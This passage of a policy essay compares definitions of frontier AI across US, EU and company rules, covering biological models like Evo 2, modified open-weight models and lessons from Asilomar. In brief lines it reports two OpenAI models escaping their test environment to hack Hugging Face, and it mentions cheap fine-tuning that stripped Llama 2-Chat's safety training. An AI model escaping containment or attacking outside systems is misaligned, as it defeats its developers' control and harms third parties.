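At the slower rate, a threshold of 10^25 in late 2026 covers models about as capable as those a 10^26 threshold covered in 2024. At the faster rate, the 10^25 threshold is more lenient than the 10^26 threshold was in 2024. The calculation assumes that the average improvement applies to the abilities that matter, which nobody has shown.

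Whether the bill would reach start-ups depends mostly on the size test. If it combines the threshold of 10^25 operations with the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's framework, a company that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, earns $40 million from AI and spends $150 million on research would have no duties until its revenue grew more than tenfold or its spending more than sixfold. If the bill used the compute threshold alone, Sacks would be right that it covers many small companies.

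His word "eventually" has some merit even with a size test, because the framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry. As more established software companies earn that much from AI and train their own models, the bill would cover more firms that are far behind the leaders. These firms would hardly be start-ups, though, and "most of Silicon Valley" is a considerable exaggeration.

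Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered a broader version of this charge in a post in August. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that whether regulation helps big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". In the post, which The Code reproduces, he also wrote that Anthropic tries to slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. His examples were SB 53's revenue test and more rigorous government testing for the strongest models, and he said that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold.

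Amodei overstated the exemption when he said that SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. A company below that figure with a frontier model must still publish the basic report and report serious incidents, though these duties are light. Lawfare notes that start-ups still dispute that such exemptions protect them. The lower compute threshold is hard to explain as self-interest, since it would cover Anthropic models that California's law misses. But Anthropic already publishes most of what the framework requires, so the new duties would burden it less than a rival that publishes little.

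Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Stricter European liability rules that apply to AI take effect on 9 December 2026. Under liability law, legislators don't have to define frontier AI, because a court decides after an injury who was responsible. Liability works best when the company can pay for the damage. A developer cannot compensate people for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

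### When the government could block a model

Safety advocates mostly criticized the conditions for stopping a dangerous model rather than the 10^25 figure. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would require the risk to be foreseeable and imminent, to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could act, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

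*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the details that angered advocates. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Since the draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, Calvin thought it could make blocking one harder than under existing law.

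The draft required independent evaluators but let them certify themselves. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks. Anthropic had warned of this danger, which it called "evaluator shopping", in its June framework. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and also suggested exploring licences for them. The draft was weaker on this point than Anthropic's own proposals.

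Commerce also could not have set standards later, either for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With many state laws overridden, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. This is a broader version of the problem with the FRONTIER Act's one-way threshold, and it is harder to defend in a bill from a company that expects AI to advance so quickly.

Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, but that its weaknesses reflected the experience of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. The June withdrawals make Anthropic's wish for a judge understandable, because a court can protect a developer from an official who wants to punish it or extract a favour. But that protection also slows down officials acting in good faith, and in an emergency the delay could do harm.

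Anthropic at first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A few days later Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a fuller answer, which Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the draft translated the framework into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted.

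He conceded most on state laws. Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he said a power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". The court procedure would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. He said the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion came from California's law, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

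Cimino compared the court procedure to the way officials deal with urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison counts against the draft. American workplace safety law lets the government ask a court for a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so officials can stop the danger quickly and leave the arguments for later. He also thought mistakes with frontier AI might be irreversible, which would justify a faster procedure than for a factory. A short temporary order followed by a full hearing would meet much of his objection and still give the developer a judge's review. Anthropic's June framework had included a similar option.

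Congress may have to start over before it settles either dispute. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then control both houses (Parekh 2026, *AI*). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and could rewrite the one-way threshold.

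## The same systems under each definition

A developer's duties can depend as much on which definition legislators chose as on what the developer built. The table below applies six tests to the same six systems. The tests are:

- the threshold of 10^26 operations in the California, New York and Illinois laws
- the EU's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk
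- the Frontier Model Forum's relative test, which a model passes if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year
- Anthropic's CB-1 level, for models that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon
- Ball and Ramakrishnan's developer threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research
- the EU's list of high-risk uses

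The leading model is a Claude model that Anthropic trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and released in 2026. The Chinese model is a current open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. The distilled model, which is invented, has 10 billion parameters and was trained by a ten-person company on 2 trillion tokens written by a leading model. It can help an amateur make a known weapon, though its general ability is far below that of last year's best models. The internal model is Anthropic's strongest unreleased model in November 2026. Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the non-profit Arc Institute published in February 2025. The scoring system, also invented, is a formula that a benefits office uses to decide whose payments to stop. It has 50 adjustable settings and was trained on past cases.

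| System | Over 10^26 (US states) | Over 10^25 (EU) | Beats last year's models | Can help make a known weapon | Developer spends over $1 billion a year | High-risk use (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Claude model | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Depends on use |
| Chinese open-weight model | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if less than a year behind | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on use |
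| Small distilled model | No | No | No | Yes | No | Depends on use |
| Anthropic's internal model | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Depends on use |
| Evo 2 | No | No | No | No, as released | Probably not | No |
| Welfare scoring system | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Nine of the 36 answers are unknown, all for the three strongest general-purpose models, the kind that frontier laws are meant to cover. Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, and according to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that even a partial disclosure had a drawback. The European Commission may know more than the public, since developers must notify it when a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations.

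In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Claude models below 10^26 include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25, which the EU uses, to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than it affects most developers. Some of the models Nesov listed therefore probably passed the EU's threshold. The European Commission could still designate a leading model that fell below it.

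The distilled model counts as frontier AI only under the definition based on dangerous ability. It took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations to train, including those used to generate its training text. That is enough to make it a general-purpose model in the EU, but not one with systemic risk, so the company has to document the model but doesn't have to test whether it can help with weapons.

The welfare system is the only one clearly on the EU's list of uses, and its place there depends on how the office built it. The AI Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote by hand. If the staff had chosen the same 50 settings themselves, each claimant's score would not change, but the system would no longer be on the list. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so being on the list gives claimants little protection for now.

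### A model that only its developer uses

Most frontier AI duties begin when a developer releases a model. California and New York, for example, don't require a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company.

Some of the two states' other duties do apply before release. According to Gluck, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. California also requires them to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents involving internal models, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

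But these duties apply only to frontier models. If the November model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic could use it throughout the company without mentioning it in its quarterly summaries. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with models below the threshold, and New York's law doesn't include that encouragement.

The FRONTIER Act, the US House bill, would require large developers to have a process for deciding whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. It has the same compute threshold and covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". American courts read "commerce" broadly, so the bill would probably cover a model that already writes much of its developer's code, though the developer might argue that a model still in testing is not yet in commercial use.

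The EU's rules for models apply mainly to those that a developer places on the market. According to a recital in the AI Act, they don't apply to a model that its developer uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meetings would be exempt. A model that writes the training data for a future commercial product is arguably essential to that product, but the recital doesn't mention such a case.

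Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would avoid these gaps, because nobody would have to count operations or decide what "release" means. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal models too.

Outsiders currently examine internal models mostly by agreement with the developer. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access but kept the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't judge that evidence for themselves.

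### Evo 2, which no test covers

Evo 2 is the only system in the table with no "yes" or "unknown" entries. It works much like a language model, but predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence instead of the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on genomes from every branch of life and described it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. It can estimate whether a mutation in a breast cancer gene is harmful and write new DNA the length of a small bacterium's genome. The team released the parameters, code and training data for anyone to use.

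The largest version has 40 billion parameters. The team trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula is meant for standard language models, and Evo 2 has a somewhat different design, but Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* gives almost the same figure, 2.25 × 10^24. That is about a forty-fifth of the American threshold and less than a quarter of the European one. Hopkins advises on policy at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where a colleague carried out Evo 2's safety evaluation.

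Other large biological models are in the same range. EDEN, which the company Basecamp Research describes in *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, has up to 28 billion parameters and 9.7 trillion letters of training data. Training the largest version took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations if it used all of that data. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, found that the largest training runs in biology were about a hundred times smaller than those at the frontier.

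A successor to Evo 2 trained with 50 times as much compute would pass 10^26 operations but might still not be a frontier model under the American laws, which cover only foundation models. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, be "designed for generality of output" and be adaptable to many distinct tasks. Evo 2's training data spans all of life but consists only of DNA, so it could count as broad or narrow. Its tasks are varied, though all of them are biological. Generality of output is the hardest requirement for it to meet, because it produces only DNA sequences and scores for them.

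Evo 2 was trained with 22 times the compute in the European Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model, but the indicator also requires a model to generate language, images or video. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) suggests two ways to bring biological models within the definition. The Commission could say that DNA and protein sequences are languages, since its guidelines don't specify human language. Or it could use the guidelines' exception for models that don't meet the indicator but are unusually general. Hopkins's test case is ESM3-large, a commercial model that connects a protein's sequence, structure and function and was trained with about 10^24 operations.

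The language argument is ingenious, but it would also cover chess models, which the guidelines leave out, because chess moves are written in a notation with its own grammar. The exception is a better route, though the Commission would have to accept that a model can be general within a single science. Hopkins prefers published guidance to case-by-case decisions, because a model that nobody brings to the Commission's attention would escape review.

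Even then, Evo 2's developers would have few new duties. An open-source release excuses them from most of the documentation, and a model developed solely for scientific research may be exempt from the Act. Safety testing would be required only if the Commission designated Evo 2 as a systemic risk. The criteria for designation mention biological sequences, so the Act's drafters evidently had such models in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so designation still depends on whether DNA counts as language.

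The other tests miss Evo 2 for different reasons. It can't answer a question in English, so it would come last on any index of general ability, although it was the largest model in its field. The Arc Institute almost certainly spends far less than $1 billion a year on AI, but Nvidia, which employs several Evo 2 researchers, spends much more, so a developer threshold would need a rule for joint projects. The EU's list of uses doesn't include designing DNA. EU law could still cover a hospital test built on Evo 2, through separate rules for medical devices, but it wouldn't cover attempts to misuse the model.

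### The 10^23 clause

One American rule did cover models like Evo 2. President Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one, for any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*). The lower threshold depended on the type of training data, so nobody had to decide whether a model was general-purpose or whether DNA counted as a language.

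Evo 2, EDEN and ESM3-large all exceed that threshold at least tenfold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that the order required developers of such models to report to the government on their security and testing. President Trump revoked the order a month before the Arc Institute released Evo 2. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent clause.

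The low threshold of 10^23 operations made sense because biological models are small, but it would also have covered modest projects. A run of that size costs about $70,000 by Heim and Koessler's estimate, or several hundred thousand dollars going by Epoch AI's survey. A university group could afford either, and universities make most of the biological models in the survey. The burden was tolerable as long as the only duty was to report.

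A more serious objection is that compute may be the wrong thing to measure in biology. Epoch AI concluded that progress there depends more on having enough good data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for misuse. The clause would cover a large model trained only on plant proteins but could exempt a small one trained on carefully chosen data about dangerous viruses.

Hopkins would instead have the US government choose which biological models to evaluate based on several factors together, including their training data, generality, compute, and how well they work with other models. Hopkins expects very few models to qualify. This approach would probably identify dangerous models better, but developers could no longer tell from a single number, before training, whether the rule applied. Officials would also need to know what was in the training data. *The time window before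 biological AI spreads*, a 2026 article, points out that outsiders can't easily evaluate models trained on private or state-controlled data.

### Safeguards on biological models

The table's "no, as released" for Evo 2 depends on a choice about training data. Brixi and colleagues left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In their tests, the model's predictions about proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and the sequences it generated for such proteins were close to random.

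That safeguard may not last, because anyone can download the model and train it further. Brixi and colleagues acknowledged that later training might get around the exclusion. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, an assessment from a Washington think tank, reported that users could already bypass the equivalent protection in the first Evo model. The test results for the original Evo 2 are therefore weak evidence about modified versions, though neither finding means that a modified version could design a working pathogen.

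Most biological models have no documented safeguards. Epoch AI found such safeguards in 95% of leading language models but only 1.4% of the other models in its survey, or about 17. It found documented risk assessments for 2.5% of all the models.

These figures overstate the problem. Many of the models design proteins or small drug molecules, and a model that can't do anything dangerous doesn't need a safeguard. Epoch AI may also have missed some safeguards because it used AI to read most of the papers, though it checked by hand every model for which it reported one. But it didn't assess whether the safeguards worked, and CSIS's finding suggests that some don't.

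Anthropic's CB-1 test might also be a poor fit for such tools. Hopkins distinguishes language models, which could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack, from some biological models, which could also make the worst possible attack more harmful. A future biological model might be useless to an amateur, and so stay below CB-1, but help an expert create something new. CB-2 covers new weapons, but only for models that could in effect replace scarce experts, so it might not cover a specialised tool that is dangerous because an expert is using it.

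### Who answers for a modified model

People routinely modify open models. About a fifth of the biological models in Epoch AI's survey are adaptations of earlier ones, and 58 of them build on one family of protein models, ESM-2. A developer in Paris or Chicago might take a Chinese open-weight model and add a language, improve its coding or remove its refusals. The original developer may not know about any of these versions.

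In the EU, somebody who modifies a model becomes its developer only by using more than a third of the original's training compute. The experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B cost less than $200, which buys about 3 × 10^20 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices. Meta trained that model on about 2 trillion tokens, so a third of its compute is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP

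The modification was roughly a thousand times too small to count. Meta would remain the developer of the original model, and nobody would have a developer's duties for the version without refusals.

The rule is harder to apply to a current Chinese model whose developer hasn't published its compute. A company that modifies the model can often estimate it, because the parameters are public and only the number of training tokens is missing. If it can't, the limit is a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. These limits differ by a factor of 100, and the company may not know which one applies, because it may also be unknown whether a model with unpublished compute has systemic risk.

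American laws leave a similar gap. A small firm that removes the safeguards from an open-weight frontier model uses far too little compute to be a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to publish a report on its version. Under the vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. That rule would have settled who was responsible for a modification that expensive, but not for one that cost $200.

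Under the FRONTIER Act, the original developer of a frontier model would have to publish a new report when it made the model's parameters public. This is a sensible time to ask what other people might do with the model, because the developer can't recall the parameters afterwards.

The EU's list of uses works better for ordinary modifications. A company that turns the Chinese model into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes responsible for a high-risk system, however little compute it used, and the employer that buys the tool also has duties. Regulators can find both more easily than whoever first altered the model. Somebody who wants help with a weapon won't register a product, so for that risk the developer that released the original model is the last one a regulator can reliably reach.

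## Where the biology cases match AI and where they do not

Regulators of biology spent fifty years choosing between boundaries that are easy to apply and boundaries that match the degree of danger, and AI legislators now face the same choice. Writers on AI often cite this history, usually the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, but its lessons apply only as far as the biology cases resemble AI.

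| | Recombinant DNA | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit covered | Experiments | Research projects | Models and the companies that develop them |
| Test | The technique, then mainly the source of the DNA and the host | The expected effect, sometimes with a list of agents, and how serious the consequences would be | Mainly training compute, often with revenue or spending; dangerous abilities in company policies |
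| Who set it | Molecular biologists, then NIH, then some cities and states | The White House and federal agencies, with advice from expert boards | Legislatures and the European Commission; developers, in their own policies |
| What gave it force | NIH grants; local ordinances | Federal research funding | Fines and market restrictions in the EU; state law in parts of the US; elsewhere, mostly promises |
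| Left off the agenda | Biological weapons, altering human genes, ownership and profit | Laboratory accidents, in the early definitions; most privately funded research | Bias, misinformation and mass automation, at the Bletchley summit |
| How the line moved, and why | Covered much less within about five years, as evidence of safety and fear of foreign competition grew | Moved in both directions, often after a shock such as the anthrax letters or COVID-19 | US state bills shrank after opposition; better algorithms then took many leading models below the number |

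### What the three fields share

In both biology and AI, officials chose tests that a laboratory or company could check in advance, but these tests did not always match the danger. The 2012 list of agents did not include MERS, and the threshold of 10^26 operations did not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. NIH's 1976 Guidelines were mostly too strict, requiring secure laboratories for work in K-12 bacteria that later proved harmless. Describing the harm itself instead left the decision to somebody's judgement in both fields.

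The way people describe a hazard also affects whose knowledge counts. At Asilomar the hazard was a microbe escaping from a laboratory, which molecular biologists understood better than anyone. *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 article by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that scientists had narrowed the question to the risks they knew best, so that everybody else had to defer to them. The historian Charles Weiner said the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends", in a passage reproduced by GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food.

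Defining the AI hazard as the dangerous abilities of the strongest models has a similar effect, because the people best placed to measure those abilities work for the developers or need their permission. Sarah Myers West, who helps run a research centre critical of the industry, makes a related complaint in AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*. She says companies ask for regulation of models above some threshold, which leaves out everything they already sell. Read literally, the Frontier Model Forum's first definition did leave those products out, but Anthropic's recent proposal for a threshold of 10^25 would cover several of its own.

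Outsiders had better access to the facts in the 1970s than they do now. Harvard's biologists disagreed in public about work whose methods were in the journals, so the nurse and the engineer on the Cambridge board could hear both sides. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* noted that OpenAI, citing competition and safety, gave no details of how it trained GPT-4. A citizens' board on AI would have to get many of its facts from the company it was judging.

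A third similarity is that a rule reaches only as far as the rule-maker's authority. NIH could bind only the institutions it funded, and a state frontier law can do little about a Chinese developer that does no business in the state. In biology, local governments filled part of the gap. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser describe civic groups in Ann Arbor, Madison, San Diego and elsewhere that debated the federal guidelines instead of simply accepting them. Cambridge residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements.

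Cambridge then became a leading centre of biotechnology. With Harvard and MIT in the city, it might have done so anyway, but the ordinance didn't drive the industry out. This modestly supports letting American states keep their own frontier AI laws, which the FRONTIER Act would override.

### Experiments and products

An experiment has a place, a date and a scientist in charge, and an unsure reviewer can ask the scientist to wait. But most frontier AI duties begin at release, when customers may already be waiting for the product.

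The scientists at Asilomar left deliberate release out of their plans because, according to Jasanoff and colleagues, they felt unable to assess the risks reliably. A frontier model on public sale has been deliberately released, so it is more like an engineered crop in a field than a plasmid in a 1975 laboratory. Crops were the part of this history that went worst, with wrecked research plots, consumer boycotts, import restrictions and a case at the World Trade Organization.

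The laboratory comparison works better for models that a company is still testing. The two OpenAI models that got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face are the closest AI has come to the escaped microbe that biologists feared. But NIH could also require researchers to use a weakened host that would die outside the laboratory. AI developers have no established way to build a useful model that stops working when somebody steals it.

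### Who could make everyone stop

Some AI leaders now want a slowdown. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for NPR (Fountain, 2026), describes this as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Suppose two companies each have $10 billion in annual revenue, and a company that pauses alone for six months loses $3 billion of it to the other. Whatever its rival does, each company then earns $3 billion more by continuing, even if both would prefer a joint pause. Only a penalty larger than $3 billion would make pausing more profitable. The largest fine in the EU's rules for general-purpose models, 3% of annual revenue, would be about $300 million.

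Biologists observed the 1974 pause even though there was no formal penalty for breaking it. Cernea Clark (2025) writes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do such experiments. Academic scientists also had no customers to lose, and they knew that NIH, which paid for much of their work, was likely to act on whatever the Asilomar meeting recommended. No public body has similar influence over the leading AI companies, which rely mainly on private money.

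Berg came to think this difference was decisive. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) quotes a 2008 article in which he advised scientists from publicly funded institutions to work with the public on regulation as early as possible. Once corporate scientists dominate a field, he wrote, "it will simply be too late". Several of the original organisers had met again in 2000 with lawyers, ethicists and historians, and the group concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited even biology, partly because commercial interests had grown so strong.

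Commercial interests were already involved in 1975, however, so the contrast with AI is one of degree. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) recounts that companies such as Merck and General Electric sent scientists to the meeting. A few weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out in time, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

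### Evidence, shocks and speed

NIH could relax its rules based on experience because K-12 was essentially the same bacterium in 1981 as in 1976. Each year without an accident was therefore evidence about the next. A year without a disaster from today's AI models is much weaker evidence about more capable successors. Legislators who want to relax a frontier rule because nothing has gone wrong would need some reason to think that the next models will resemble current ones.

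Officials revised the dual-use rules mostly after alarming events, and the revisions tended to address the most recent one. After the H5N1 papers, they wrote a special rule for H5N1, and after COVID-19, they lowered how severe a disease had to be for the rules to apply. OpenAI followed the same pattern when it asked California to cover models still in testing, weeks after its own models hacked Hugging Face. An incident gives legislators a reason to act, but the next one may be quite different.

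A list of pathogens goes out of date when a new one appears or somebody alters a harmless one, whereas a compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve, even if nobody attempts anything new. In 1978, NIH's committee began changing its rules every few months, and that practice may therefore be more useful to AI regulators than any of the boundaries the committee drew. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds only every two years.

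### Asilomar as a model for AI

In a letter in Newsday's *Musings* (2026), a reader asked AI companies and scientists to convene a meeting like Asilomar. *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace's study for the AI safety institute MIRI, examined whether the conference was the success it is said to be and what lessons it might offer for AI.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held an AI conference at the same site. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk took part, and Musk was also a sponsor. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers surveyed participants, revised a draft in small groups and kept 23 principles that each had at least 90% support. One principle concerned "highly autonomous AI systems" and another "advanced AI", but the list included no test for whether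 a system counted as either.

The 1975 statement matched precautions to risks, and NIH soon turned it into conditions for grants. Both steps changed what happened in laboratories. The organisers of the AI meeting borrowed the 1975 meeting's setting and search for consensus, but their principles did not sort systems by risk, and no funder adopted them as conditions. Stilgoe (2023), who studies science and technology policy at University College London, calls the AI principles weak and speculative and thinks principles like these have done little to make the technology more ethical.

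The institute's open letter of March 2023 was closer to the Berg letter. It called for a six-month pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and more than 30,000 people signed it. Berg's committee had named two kinds of experiment that a biologist could recognise in a research plan, but the 2023 letter gave no measure of power. A company could not have known for certain, before training a model, whether the pause applied to it. A clearer definition probably wouldn't have stopped the companies, since they were competing for customers and carried on training.

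The newest Asilomar principles came from a meeting there in April 2026 on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, a subject the 1975 organisers had partly ruled out. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) gives "frontier AI developers" a "special responsibility" to help anticipate such risks but does not define that group. The host institution also wants a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts jointly decide which abilities need scrutiny or limits, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. A standing body could revise its decisions, as NIH's committee did, but under this proposal experts would still choose which hazards to consider.

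The good safety record of recombinant DNA work since the 1975 meeting doesn't show that self-regulation would contain a technology that turned out to be very dangerous. Most of the experiments may never have been dangerous, and James Watson complained at the time that nobody could measure the risks.

### The case against Asilomar

Critics regard the Asilomar meeting as a way for scientists to keep decisions to themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy said in 1975 that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." In 1974, before the meeting, David Baltimore, one of its organisers, described it as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to a statement by campaign groups on GMWatch. Hurlbut argues that self-regulation gave scientists autonomy in the short run but eventually produced "reactive distrust". Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy,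 made a similar argument at a 2025 session on who takes part in discussions of AI. She said Asilomar had put technical experts ahead of the public and had neglected issues such as the consolidation of agriculture (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*, 2025).

The critics are right about the agenda and the guest list, but the scientists did not keep the public out for long. Cambridge held its hearing sixteen months after the Asilomar meeting, and by the end of 1978 NIH had added people from outside science to its committee. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that the biologists' self-policing was a small part of a larger process. This weakens both the charge that Asilomar shut down democratic debate and the case for copying Asilomar by itself.

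It is harder to show that the closed meeting at Asilomar in 1975 caused the later distrust. Engineered insulin and engineered crops both came out of the research that the meeting allowed to resume, but the public accepted engineered medicine much more readily. People with diabetes could see how insulin helped them, while shoppers gained little from a crop that tolerated a weedkiller. The exclusions from the meeting may have made the dispute over crops worse, but they can't explain the difference in acceptance.

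Blue and Hogan extend the criticism to the 2017 AI meeting, which they say promoted concern for the distant future, restricted public engagement and entrenched the industry's control. They put attendance at over 1,000 and list Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, among the absent. The attendee list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn 2017) has fewer than 160 names, including Whittaker's. Speakers included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Several other critics Blue and Hogan name, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, are not on the list. The meeting was therefore more exclusive than Blue and Hogan supposed, but its guests were more varied.

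### The anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary. The organisers tried to answer the old complaints by inviting social scientists, activists, artists, members of Indigenous peoples and 60 younger researchers. One of the five themes was AI and biotechnology. Participants published 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of those present. Cobb, who took part, found the one on AI in biotechnology the most detailed. It proposes ways to assess risk and prevent misuse.

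Cernea Clark reports that discussions about releasing engineered organisms focused less on drawing clear regulatory lines than on the need for an inclusive process, and that the lack of progress frustrated some participants. The 1975 meeting addressed one narrow question, which participants settled by vote. A more open agenda made the 2025 meeting fairer but made it harder to produce a usable rule. AI legislators who debate workplace bias and biological weapons together can expect the same difficulty, which is a practical reason to write separate rules for each.

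Inviting a wider range of people didn't guarantee a complete agenda either. Participants hardly discussed gain-of-function research, though the organisers had explicitly raised it, and they did not debate human genetic engineering at all. Jasanoff and colleagues had recommended repeatedly revisiting which risks matter instead of expecting one summit to settle the question. NIH's committee came closer to this than any of the Asilomar meetings because anyone could propose a change and get a public vote on it. However, the committee dealt mainly with laboratory safety.
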